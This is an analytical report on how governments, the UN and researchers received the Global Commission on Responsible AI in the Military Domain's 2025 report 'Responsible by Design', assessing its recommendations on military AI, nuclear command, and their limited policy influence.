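# Reception and Criticism of "Responsible by Design", the Report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain

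## What does the report recommend, and does any of it bind states?

*Responsible by Design* gives guidance on how states, armed forces and companies should develop and use artificial intelligence for military purposes. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM, "the Commission" below), an independent body that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, published the report in September 2025. No state has signed it, and it has no legal force. In a few places, though, the commissioners urge states to make new international law.

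### Where the report came from

The Commission grew out of a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands reported in *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) that some 2,000 delegates from governments, business, universities and civil society attended. The summit resulted from the Dutch parliament's call two years earlier for its government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023).

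The summit produced a Call to Action, not a treaty. In it, governments acknowledged the risks of military AI and promised to share knowledge and keep talking. The Commission says 58 states endorsed it. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published the following month, gives the number as 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported that human rights experts and academics immediately noted that the statement was not legally binding.

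Diplomats call a text of this sort soft law, meaning a declaration, set of principles or piece of guidance that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation. A government that disregards it may face political consequences, but other states cannot hold it to account in law. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, and breaking it breaches international law. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced more soft law when 63 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, which goes further into implementation. The Blueprint "invites" states, companies and others to act, and says that military AI applications should be used responsibly "throughout their entire life cycle" (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*). Pathways to Action, the non-binding outcome document of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026,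 took note of the Commission's report.

Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the Commission. Its 17 commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Another 31 experts advised them. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, ran the secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. According to HCSS, the Commission ended its work with the report.

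The chair and commissioners alone are responsible for the report's text, which they say reflects their own judgement. But GC REAIM thanks ministries from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Spain, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya for comments during the drafting, along with staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several research bodies. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*, the British foreign office also paid for the advisers' series of policy notes.

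### Military AI is wider than autonomous weapons

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, from sorting job applications to guiding missiles. GC REAIM divides it into twelve activities. Seven are administrative or preparatory, such as logistics, medicine and procurement, and five are operational. The commissioners rated each activity on how much it differs from civilian uses, how much harm a failure could do, how heavily the system relies on machine learning, and how easily an error could spread to other systems. They concluded that governments should attend first to command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and their platforms, and cyber and information operations.

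Weapons therefore take up one of the twelve rows, and autonomous weapons are only part of that row. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some are decades old. Since the 1980s, more than 40 states have fielded ship-mounted guns that can detect and destroy incoming missiles on their own. Israel's Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, can do the same to a radar station.

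A decision support system, by contrast, advises a human decision-maker, for example by proposing targets, and does not itself attack. Singapore's armed forces are testing and gradually introducing such a command system, whose algorithms match weapons to targets and offer the commander a choice of strikes.

The distinction has legal consequences. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Software that recommends a building to an officer, who then approves the strike, generally falls outside those talks, even though a mistake in it can kill the same people. One reason the commissioners give for their broad scope is that earlier initiatives had concentrated either on civilian AI or narrowly on autonomous weapons, and had neglected the rest. This is reasonable, but it also means that the report, at some sixty pages,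 contains rather little about the weapons that prompted the Dutch parliament to act.

### Responsibility by design

The report's central idea, responsibility by design, is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout the system's life. The report divides that life into nine stages, from before development to reuse or retirement, using a scheme from the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

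The example below applies the Commission's steps to a hypothetical army that wants software to propose targets for its artillery.

Before anyone writes code, the planners set down what the software is for and what it is not for. Say they restrict it to armoured vehicles in open country. Legal and ethical experts join them at this point and plan how the army will meet its obligations at every later stage. The developers then check the training images for bias and for tampering by an adversary. They can also draw on several design techniques that GC REAIM describes:

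- Fixed moral boundaries, which the software cannot cross. In this case it would return no targets inside a town.
- "Defeaters", meaning signals or outside evidence that give an operator grounds to question or override a recommendation.
- Flags for hard choices, where no option is clearly better and the software passes the decision to a person.

Under the report's recommendations, testers then hold the system to the standard that the army already applies to other safety-critical equipment. They repeat the tests after significant updates, and more often if the software keeps learning in the field. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The commissioners doubt that this review is enough, because private companies now do so much of the development. They also want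 evaluations before deployment, and they encourage states to use procurement contracts to make suppliers show early how they have reduced the risks.

Officers who will use the software need training in the mistakes people make with such tools. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Anchoring, a subtler mistake, is relying too heavily on the first figure seen. If the software first estimates that a strike will kill two civilians, that figure can still influence an officer's judgement after new information has contradicted it.

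While the software is in use, the army logs its settings, its outputs and when a human intervened. The software alerts the operator when it encounters an unexpected situation that may threaten civilians or other protected people. If it produces a strange output, investigators ask whether the crew followed procedure and whether the system should be in service at all. After operations, the army reviews the results and decides whether to keep, modify or retire the software. Retirement has its own procedure, which includes wiping the data.

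The reason for these measures is that the officer using the system cannot repair a fault that entered with the training data years before. "Responsible by Design" says risks should not pass to "end-users who may have limited capacity to resolve systemic flaws". It acknowledges that attention to law at the design stage does not guarantee that a system will be accurate in operation, and that there is little empirical evidence so far that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. It does not dwell on a further weakness, which is that the army in the example runs nearly all of these checks on itself. Short of a treaty, the closest the Commission comes to outside inspection is a proposed cycle of self-assessment and peer review among states.

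### Three principles and five core recommendations

The Commission's three guiding principles restate this approach in general terms. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. It must go through structured design, development and testing, so that humans keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions. The people who build and use it must have the training and institutional support to exercise informed judgement.

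In the first of the report's five core recommendations, GC REAIM urges states to base military AI on ethics and existing international law, which includes working out in detail which uses are unlawful. The report does not list those uses itself, although it names "demarcating acceptable and unacceptable uses" as an aim of the recommendations. Part of this is already binding, independently of the report, because international humanitarian law, which governs how force is used in armed conflict, applies whatever the technology. An army that cannot tell civilians from combatants with its new software may not use the software as an excuse.

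On a plain reading, the heading of the next recommendation, on nuclear weapons, is stronger than the text under it. "Responsible by Design" calls on states to agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to authorise nuclear use should remain under human control. Two sentences later, it allows states to pursue this through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A policy declaration is ordinarily soft law, which the next government can withdraw. The two sentences could be reconciled if such declarations were binding, and the International Court of Justice held in 1974, in cases about French nuclear tests in the Pacific, that a public declaration can bind a state that intends to be bound. But the report does not make this argument, and governments seldom draft policy statements with that intention.

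The weaker route would not require much of the major powers either. In a footnote, the commissioners state that France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all made the commitment in some form. They cite two documents, a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States and a news report of a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi. Neither contains a commitment by Russia, and the footnote leaves out the other nuclear-armed states.

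The recommendation is also narrow, since it covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems and communications that decision depends on. Earlier in 2025, GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* to the UN Secretary-General had reported a stricter view, held by a number of members and advisers, that integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications was a red line.

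The remaining three recommendations are about policy and institutions, and a state could carry them out without signing a treaty. The report recommends that states adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing. It also recommends that they set up a permanent dialogue among governments, industry and civil society, which could start with a yearly REAIM meeting and eventually move to the UN. Finally, it recommends that they develop a network of experts to help governments, particularly with knowledge and skills that many of them lack.

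### What the Commission wrote about new law

GC REAIM had already explained its caution in the submission to the UN. It wrote that binding regimes are "challenging for general purpose technologies", while codes of conduct and ethical principles can complement treaties and allow a faster response to technical change. Binding regimes are indeed hard to apply to AI, because the same image-recognition model can sort parcels or find tanks, and inspectors cannot count models the way they count missiles.

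The report does unambiguously call for one treaty, though in its detailed guidance for policymakers and not in its five core recommendations. It says states should "draft and negotiate a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement" to reduce the risk of accidents and unintended escalation, with some transparency about military AI in peacetime, and it offers no softer alternative. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made after a series of accidents in the 1960s to settle how their ships and aircraft would behave around one another. A similar agreement could matter a good deal for two navies with uncrewed vessels in the same strait, but it would not govern whom an army may target in a war.

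The next item is much looser. States could "consider" further mechanisms, including a framework convention on military AI, a treaty that sets general duties and usually leaves the detail to later agreements. Alternatively, they could develop a soft-law framework with an implementation mechanism, modelled on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and its self-assessment tool. The commissioners do not choose between the two, but they seem to favour the soft-law framework, since it is the only one for which they describe a first step, preparatory discussions.

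The report does not propose a ban, a treaty or any other new rule on autonomous weapons. The core recommendations mention the subject once, as a possible topic for a working group within the permanent dialogue, and the executive summary's version of that recommendation omits the mention. The closing chapter lists autonomous weapons last among three areas for further diplomacy. The commissioners want work on them to "continue", with the UN and the ICRC among the partners. A footnote there cites, without endorsing it, the October 2023 joint call in which the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president urged states to adopt new prohibitions and restrictions.

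Before its recommendations, *Responsible by Design* notes growing international support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some systems and regulate others. It also quotes a UN advisory body that wanted a red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. The recommendations include neither measure. Two of the commissioners had gone much further in their own work. In 2023 Russell argued in the journal *Nature* that the world must ban AI weapons, and O'Connell published an article on the legal and ethical case for banning autonomous ones. The report cites both pieces in its footnotes and records no dissent from either commissioner.

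## How did governments, armed forces and researchers respond to the report?

Governments welcomed the report politely in autumn 2025 and seem to have said little about it in public since. Most of the detailed praise came from its sponsors or people who helped write it. The sharpest critics of "responsible" military AI have objected to the general idea or to the summits, without naming the report.

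### Ten ministries commented on drafts

The Commission showed its drafts to outside readers twice, first in a red-teaming exercise in February and March 2025, in which readers looked for weaknesses, and then in a "silent procedure" in July and August. In diplomacy, this usually means that a near-final text counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. The acknowledgements do not explain whether an objection could have blocked the text.

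GC REAIM lists ten ministries from six countries as having sent comments. They are the defence and foreign ministries of the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Spain and South Korea, and the defence ministries of Singapore and Kenya. Three of these countries are the hosts of the three REAIM summits. The list includes no ministry from the United States, China, Russia, France, India or Israel.

The other readers included five people from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, and one each from the ICRC, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund that allied governments finance.

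Approval from the Dutch, South Korean or Spanish government is therefore weak evidence that the report persuaded anyone, since officials there had read it before publication and could ask for changes. This need not have compromised the commissioners, who insist that the judgements are their own, and guidance for armed forces is probably better if some of them have read it in draft. But the acknowledgements list the readers' names without their comments, so an outsider cannot tell whether the loose wording on nuclear weapons reflects the commissioners' own caution or a ministry's.

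### The launch at the United Nations

Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, presented the report to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, his ministers later told parliament. HCSS says he announced it on 24 September, in a Security Council debate on AI. He may have done both. *The artificial intelligence we want*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports him as saying that AI can advance faster than expected and that the UN must keep it on the agenda.

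The press took little notice. Elizabeth Russell (2025), in *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, a short item for the American magazine World, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had agreed with Schoof and that the United States had rejected global governance of AI in response to the recommendations. The remarks she cites match those in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the Security Council debate, which shows that Guterres spoke before any government did and so was not answering Schoof. He repeated his own call for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and he welcomed the REAIM initiative without mentioning the report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, did reject "centralized control" of AI by international bodies, but he did not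 mention the report either, and nothing in it would give an international body such control.

Russia's delegate called the REAIM summits "destructive in nature", complained that most developing countries had not been invited to Seoul, and asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible. In the same debate, France and Pakistan praised the Dutch and South Korean work. These comments all concerned the REAIM process, and HCSS itself acknowledges that critics fault it for lacking the inclusivity and formal legitimacy of the UN. The Commission's work only partly answers the Russian complaint. The Commission met in five regions of the world, and its members included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and experts from Africa, India, Latin America and the Gulf. But they served as individuals, so their membership did not give a say to governments excluded from the summits.

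Nakamitsu (2025), the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, gave the fullest official assessment on 16 October, at a launch event alongside the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Her *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* praised the report for practical guidance across a system's whole life, for explaining the technology in accessible terms, and for responsibility by design, which she thought diplomats should study more closely. She also commended its red lines and its proposal for a permanent dialogue.

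She made the report's red lines sound stricter than they are. She credited the report with "prohibiting the use of AI to autonomously select and engage targets", but the report only quotes another body's call for that red line and does not adopt it. She also took "particular note" of the report's call for a legally binding instrument on the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not mention that the same recommendation would accept national declarations.

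Nakamitsu welcomed the proposal for a permanent dialogue because Guterres had recommended something similar in his report on military AI that June. The Commission had sent Guterres a submission for that report, so he may not have reached this view independently.

She praised the report but made no commitments for her own office, such as a working group, budget or timetable. She said the report's "real value will be measured by the actions it inspires" and encouraged the Commission to make implementation a priority, although its work had ended with the report. She also urged states to consider which recommendations they could pursue in UN forums.

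Everyone else on the programme had a stake in the report. The Dutch and South Korean disarmament ambassadors spoke for the governments behind REAIM. Sofia Romansky, who drafted the report, presented its findings. Michael Horowitz, a commissioner, said that all states should be able to support its practical recommendations. Giacomo Persi Paoli, an expert adviser to the Commission who also works for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said that responsibility had to be a deliberate choice and that states could do a lot domestically to reduce the risks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador, invited feedback. The UN's account of the GC REAIM event does not mention any feedback from other governments.

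Dutch speakers did not mention the Commission's report in three speeches to the First Committee that month. In den Bosch discussed military AI at some length in the general statement (Kingdom of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*, 2025), and his colleague Kim van der Sluis returned to it in the statement on other disarmament measures (Kingdom of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*, 2025). Both presented Guterres's report as the basis for a new resolution. The third speech, on conventional weapons, dealt with autonomous weapons (Kingdom of the Netherlands, 2025). The omission may have been tactical, since states that distrust REAIM could more easily vote for a text based on a UN document, but the speakers did not explain it.

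### What the Dutch government promised

The Dutch government, which sponsored the commission, replied formally on 15 December 2025 in a letter to parliament from the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, and the foreign minister, David van Weel. A year earlier, parliament had passed a motion asking the government to keep a leading role in the international dialogue on military AI and, if possible, to arrive at international norms. The letter, *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), describes what the ministers had done in response to the motion.

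In the five-page letter, the government promised to discuss the report's recommendations with other countries over the following months. It also said that the defence ministry was examining how to implement those addressed to armed forces.

The ministers' response went further than anything Nakamitsu offered, but it still lacked specifics. Three months earlier, in the report's foreword, the same two men had hoped that it would spark action, yet their response did not name the countries, set a deadline or indicate which recommendations they accepted. They expected three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026 to help determine the follow-up, so it depended partly on other states. They also acknowledged that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms, and that the Netherlands could not risk falling behind in military AI while the United States and China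 invested heavily.

At a UNIDIR conference in March 2025, six months before the report appeared, the Netherlands presented its own blueprint for defence organisations that want to put responsible AI policy into practice. If Dutch forces now adopt checks at every stage of a system's life, it will take some work to establish whether those checks came from the blueprint or the report.

The report soon dropped out of public view. A month before the letter, van Weel (2025) spoke in Eindhoven about how to trust AI on the battlefield (*Speech by David van Weel at the AI Summit Brainport 2025*). He expressed pride in REAIM and the UN resolutions but did not mention the report. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), which announced a new AI strategy the following July, does not mention it either. One speech or press notice proves little, but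 a foreign minister's speech on trusting AI in battle was a very good opportunity to mention the report.

### Other armed forces

No other armed force seems to have announced that it will follow the report. The closest thing to a response is *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal in which Assaad, Dorsey and Renic gathered twelve articles on how to build checks into military AI, from research and procurement through to use.

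That is very close to responsibility by design, and many of the same people were involved. Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey were expert advisers to the Commission and helped to revise its drafts. Advisers, including Adam Hepworth, a serving lieutenant colonel, wrote or co-wrote five of the twelve articles. However, the editors' introduction does not refer to the report, and an army's research journal does not set army policy. The advisers' ideas clearly have an audience in the Australian army, but they might have had one without the Commission.

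The governments whose armed forces' conduct would matter most reject the report's premise. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, reported that the United States told the committee it was integrating AI into its forces and considered efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". Russia saw no convincing argument for limiting any weapon that uses AI. Neither government was judging the report itself, which leaves implementation to states. An American commander could adopt most of its testing and training advice without any change in US diplomacy.

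### Scholars and the question of compliance

Apart from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, which compared the report with the A Coruña summit text, independent researchers do not appear to have assessed its substance at any length in its first fourteen months. One likely reason is that the field is small and the Commission had already recruited many of the potential reviewers. Its chair, commissioners and advisers come to 49 people, including several of the obvious candidates to review the pages on weapons law.

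Some broader objections to military AI apply to the report, whether or not the critics had it in mind. Ray Acheson, who edits the monitor for a feminist peace organisation, argues that the risks come from the technology itself, not only from its misuse. Programmers build bias into algorithms, knowingly or not, and the systems produce false outputs. The commissioners would reply that this is why they want checks on training data and repeated tests. That answers the objection for faults that testers can find in time.

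Elke Schwarz (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*. She grants that work on "responsibility by design" and life-cycle requirements is important, using the Commission's phrase without naming the Commission or its report in that sentence. But she argues that such work largely concerns whether a system complies with the law, and that a lawful act can still be wrong. She understands responsibility as a relation between people, in which whoever uses force must be able to answer to those it affects and must see them as human beings, not data. In her view, asking what would make an instrument of violence legally compliant distracts from whether present policy is leading to a more violent future.

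An essay from within military education comes close to this. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, which a US Defense Department institute in Honolulu published in May 2026, separates procedural correctness from conscience and warns against mistaking traceability for accountability. The warning applies directly to the logs that the Commission wants armies to keep, which can show that an officer approved a strike at 14:06 but not whether the officer thought about it.

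The commissioners ask for ethical as well as legal compliance, and they apply this to military institutions as well as software, so "legal compliance" is too narrow a description of the report. Several of their measures, such as the flags for hard choices, call for human judgement as well as a lawful result. The proposed incidents agreement, which is meant to stop accidents from escalating, also partly answers Schwarz's question about a more violent future.

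Yet most of this advice applies only after a state has decided that it wants the system. The Dutch ministers' foreword describes the aim as reaping the benefits of AI while mitigating its challenges, and someone who doubts that faster targeting is a benefit will find few grounds in the recommendations for refusing it. Schwarz is right about that limit, but compliance still matters because armies are already buying these systems, and the engineers who specify them need answers that a theory of responsibility between persons will not supply. The decision whether to buy them belongs to cabinets and parliaments, which get less help from the report.

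Gaza is a hard case for anyone who puts much weight on design. Perry World House, the institute that the commissioner Horowitz directs, discusses Lavender and Gospel in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. The Israeli army has used this software to generate targets in Gaza. The paper argues that such systems could in principle pass the legal review that Article 36 requires of new weapons, because the problem is less their design than how an army uses them. They produce so many targets, so quickly, that complying with the law becomes harder in practice. The best defence of *Responsible by Design* is that its checks continue through deployment and review. An army could also write a limit into the specification, for example on how many proposed targets one officer may handle in an hour, but it would have to choose that limit itself and keep to it during a war.

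### Industry's influence on the rules

Governments want companies involved in discussions about rules for military AI because companies build much of the technology. In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI warn that this engagement can give companies undue influence over policies and standards. States insist that they alone make the decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control is not enough, because officials who lack expertise may still depend on a company's account of what is possible. They discuss the REAIM process and the A Coruña document, which urges closer links with industry, but do not single out the Commission's report. Neither served on the Commission, but their SIPRI colleagues Vincent Boulanin and Netta Goussac contributed to its work, Boulanin as an adviser and Goussac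 by commenting on the drafts.

There is little sign that companies had undue influence on the report. The list of commenters includes no arms manufacturers or AI developers, and the closest to a commercial interest is the NATO Innovation Fund. Ministries were much better represented. The executive summary is also fairly blunt about business, stating that rapid innovation, driven by private investment and military demand, often comes at the expense of safe practice.

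The report's proposals carry a greater danger. Its permanent dialogue would give industry a regular seat beside governments, and a ministry with three AI specialists would meet suppliers with thousands. The report offers two remedies. The first, a network of experts, is close to what SIPRI means by engaging industry from "a position of informed authority". The second, a set of procurement terms, would give a buyer some leverage because it could refuse to pay. Large defence ministries could probably make these remedies work. A small ministry that cannot run its own tests would still rely on the seller's evidence, and if its network of experts includes people who also consult for the seller, the network's advice may not be worth much.

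## What has the report changed in policy?

Pathways to Action, the non-binding document from the A Coruña summit, appears to be the only text agreed by governments that names the report. Ideas resembling the Commission's have also appeared at the United Nations and in defence ministries, but most have older sources, and some appeared there too early for the report to have been the cause.

### The mention in Pathways to Action

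Five commissioners presented the report to the summit's plenary session, which met on 4 and 5 February 2026. HCSS (2026), the Commission's secretariat, later wrote that the reference in Pathways to Action showed a "direct contribution to advancing policy action at the international level".

The reference comes in the fourth of 28 paragraphs, where the REAIM states "take note of" the report and its recommendations, in particular its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance, and oversight and accountability throughout a system's life. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of a document is about the least that states can do short of leaving it out. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval in its own texts. Drafters use "welcome" to show approval and "endorse" to show stronger approval. Singling out some of the report's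 ideas is slightly more favorable than only taking note of it, but those ideas are general themes and include none of the proposals for new agreements or institutions.

Paragraph 9 is better evidence of influence. The states invite governments, companies and others to develop and promote a "responsible by design" approach, from the earliest planning stages to decommissioning. They adopted the report's title and central idea within five months of its publication, in a document that cites the report five paragraphs earlier. The drafters are unlikely to have come up with the phrase independently.

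The Seoul Blueprint had already said in 2024 that armed forces should use AI responsibly throughout its life cycle, so the Commission mostly contributed the phrase "responsible by design" and a stronger emphasis on starting early. The summit's three hosts had also commented on the drafts, so some of the shared wording may have come from them.

### What the states left out

Three weeks after the summit, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu found in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that Pathways to Action included all three of the Commission's guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations. They suggested that the other three recommendations may not have resonated with states.

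The table sets their reading beside the nearest wording in the summit text.

| Core recommendation | RSIS's reading | Nearest wording in Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethics and international law | Present | Comply with applicable law; keep states and individuals accountable (paragraphs 8 to 10) |
| Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Missing | None |
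| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Present | Support human judgement; test systems; set clear chains of command; name a responsible official (paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 to 21) |
| Set up a permanent dialogue | Missing | Future REAIM hosts should strengthen links with industry (paragraph 28) |
| Develop a network of experts | Missing | Regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and contact directories (paragraph 24) |

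RSIS is generous in finding two of the Commission's recommendations in Pathways to Action, the summit text. The Commission wanted states to work out a list of unlawful uses of military AI, but the text contains no such list and no plan to make one. On human responsibility, it says only that the degree of human involvement "should be appropriate", considering factors such as the operational context, fatigue, and the risks and benefits. A government could meet that standard with almost any arrangement it was willing to defend.

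RSIS is slightly too strict about the missing items. Paragraph 24 would give a small defence ministry much of what the Commission hoped an expert network would provide, although it does not specify who would fund or run the hubs. Paragraph 28 matches the Commission's proposals less closely. It presupposes more summits but sets no timetable and creates no standing body.

The nuclear omission is the most telling, because the REAIM states wrote less on this subject after the Commission's recommendation than they had before it. RSIS finds this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. But that cannot fully explain the omission, because the United States, the United Kingdom and France all endorsed the earlier Seoul Blueprint, which stressed human control and involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

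RSIS compared only the core recommendations, so its comparison omits the proposed AI incidents agreement. The closest equivalent in Pathways to Action is paragraph 23, under which states are to take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis", including considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Navies could use such arrangements to stop an accident from escalating, but no government would have to respond.

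The recommendations that survived broadly matched what REAIM had agreed before the Commission reported. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report on the consultations that preceded the A Coruña summit, Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR writes that the Seoul document's principles already included compliance with international law and ethics, and safeguards against malfunctions. The two recommendations that RSIS found in the text would probably have been there without the Commission's report.

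### Fewer endorsements than in Seoul

Pathways to Action also has less support than its predecessors. When the summit closed, 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. A later, undated list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 signatories, compared with 63 for the Seoul Blueprint.

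Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document. Both had supported the Call to Action in The Hague, and the United States had also supported the Blueprint, which China had not. This is therefore the first REAIM document without the support of either country. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on the Spanish list of endorsing countries. About two-thirds of the countries listed are European, and only four are African. The list also includes all six countries whose ministries commented on the Commission's drafts.

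Delegates told Dawn that some countries were hesitant to sign joint agreements for reasons that had little to do with the text. They cited tension between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about the future of that relationship. RSIS adds that governments lost momentum when the summit was delayed from late 2025 into 2026, by which time the United States and Europe were also at odds over Greenland. It rejects the idea that states were moving to a rival UN process, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

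Afina, who advised on the REAIM process, linked the loss of signatures to the document itself. She told Dawn that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. If she is right, the summit lost signatures because it took a step from principles to practice, as the Commission had urged states to do. But nobody has reported that a government refused to sign because of the Commission's report or the paragraph mentioning it.

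The Dutch defence minister was more optimistic. In a speech at the summit, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) said, "REAIM is alive, growing stronger, and here to stay." As evidence, he cited the more than 50 countries that had endorsed the Call to Action, the more than 90 participants in Seoul, and the UN resolutions. The first two figures aren't comparable, since one counts endorsements and the other participants, and the summit he was addressing had fewer of both than the one in Seoul. The UN resolutions are stronger evidence, because the Dutch and South Koreans have won far more support in those votes than REAIM has ever had.

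Brekelmans was more frank about the obstacles in his comments to Dawn. He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each might accept restrictions if the others did, but none wants to be the only one restrained.

### The United Nations went ahead on its own track

The UN began its work on military AI before the Commission had finished. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on the subject and report on them. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that the First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it. The Commission's report cannot have influenced that resolution or Guterres's report of June 2025.

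The next resolution, 80/58, followed in December 2025 and arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against. The United States had supported the 2024 text but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation objected that the resolution risked opening an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

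This resolution came after the Commission's report but grew out of Guterres's report, as the Netherlands said when proposing it. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, likewise treat the Geneva talks as the second stage of the process that began with resolution 79/239. All three work for the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International.

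The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants worried that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for human judgement. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. They reached no consensus, and Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that they should keep talking, however, and the South Korean ambassador asked states to think about next steps before the General Assembly met in the autumn.

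Most states wanted a new UN process, and many saw an open-ended working group, a negotiating body that any member state may join, as the obvious form. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that several governments wanted such a group to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building or how to design responsible systems. The second topic sounds much like the Commission's central idea, but it is also an obvious one to discuss after three summits on responsible military AI. Neither Klare nor Just Security mentions the Commission's report when describing the talks.

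China supported a new process. Russia said it did not object to dialogue in principle, but wanted all decisions made by consensus and all the big powers involved. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. Just Security observes that this suggestion was perhaps mischievous, because American opposition had already kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026.

In the autumn the Netherlands and South Korea won a third resolution, as the South Korean government announced in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement's keywords include "structured dialogue", REAIM and UNIDIR, but not the Commission or its report. A structured dialogue would be a step towards the Commission's fourth core recommendation. But Guterres had recommended something similar before the report appeared, and most of the states in Geneva had just asked for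 such a dialogue, so it could have come about without the report.

Just Security had expected many governments to hold back until the CCW talks on autonomous weapons reached a decision in November. Those talks ended with an agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### A new centre in Geneva

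On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva talks, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. In October it announced a forum within the centre to bring together people from every relevant sector who work on military AI. It is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies. Robin Geiss, the institute's director, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

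Together, the centre and the forum do much of what the Commission wanted from its permanent dialogue and network of experts. The report's influence is plausible, since Persi Paoli has worked with both bodies. But UNIDIR was already running regional consultations for REAIM in 2024 and had its own contacts with industry and governments. ABC News's account of the initiative does not mention the report, and Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

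The funding complicates RSIS's explanation for the gaps in Pathways to Action. Harjani and Liu argued that states would be wary of new platforms because of the resources needed to sustain them, but within months two governments that vote against UN resolutions on military AI were funding a UN centre on the subject. Perhaps they are more willing to fund research and discussion than to join a process that might lead to rules.

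### Nuclear weapons

In late 2025 the General Assembly voted on Resolution 80/23, which calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that integrate AI. The resolution is close to the Commission's second core recommendation but stricter in one respect, because it covers these systems as well as the decision to launch.

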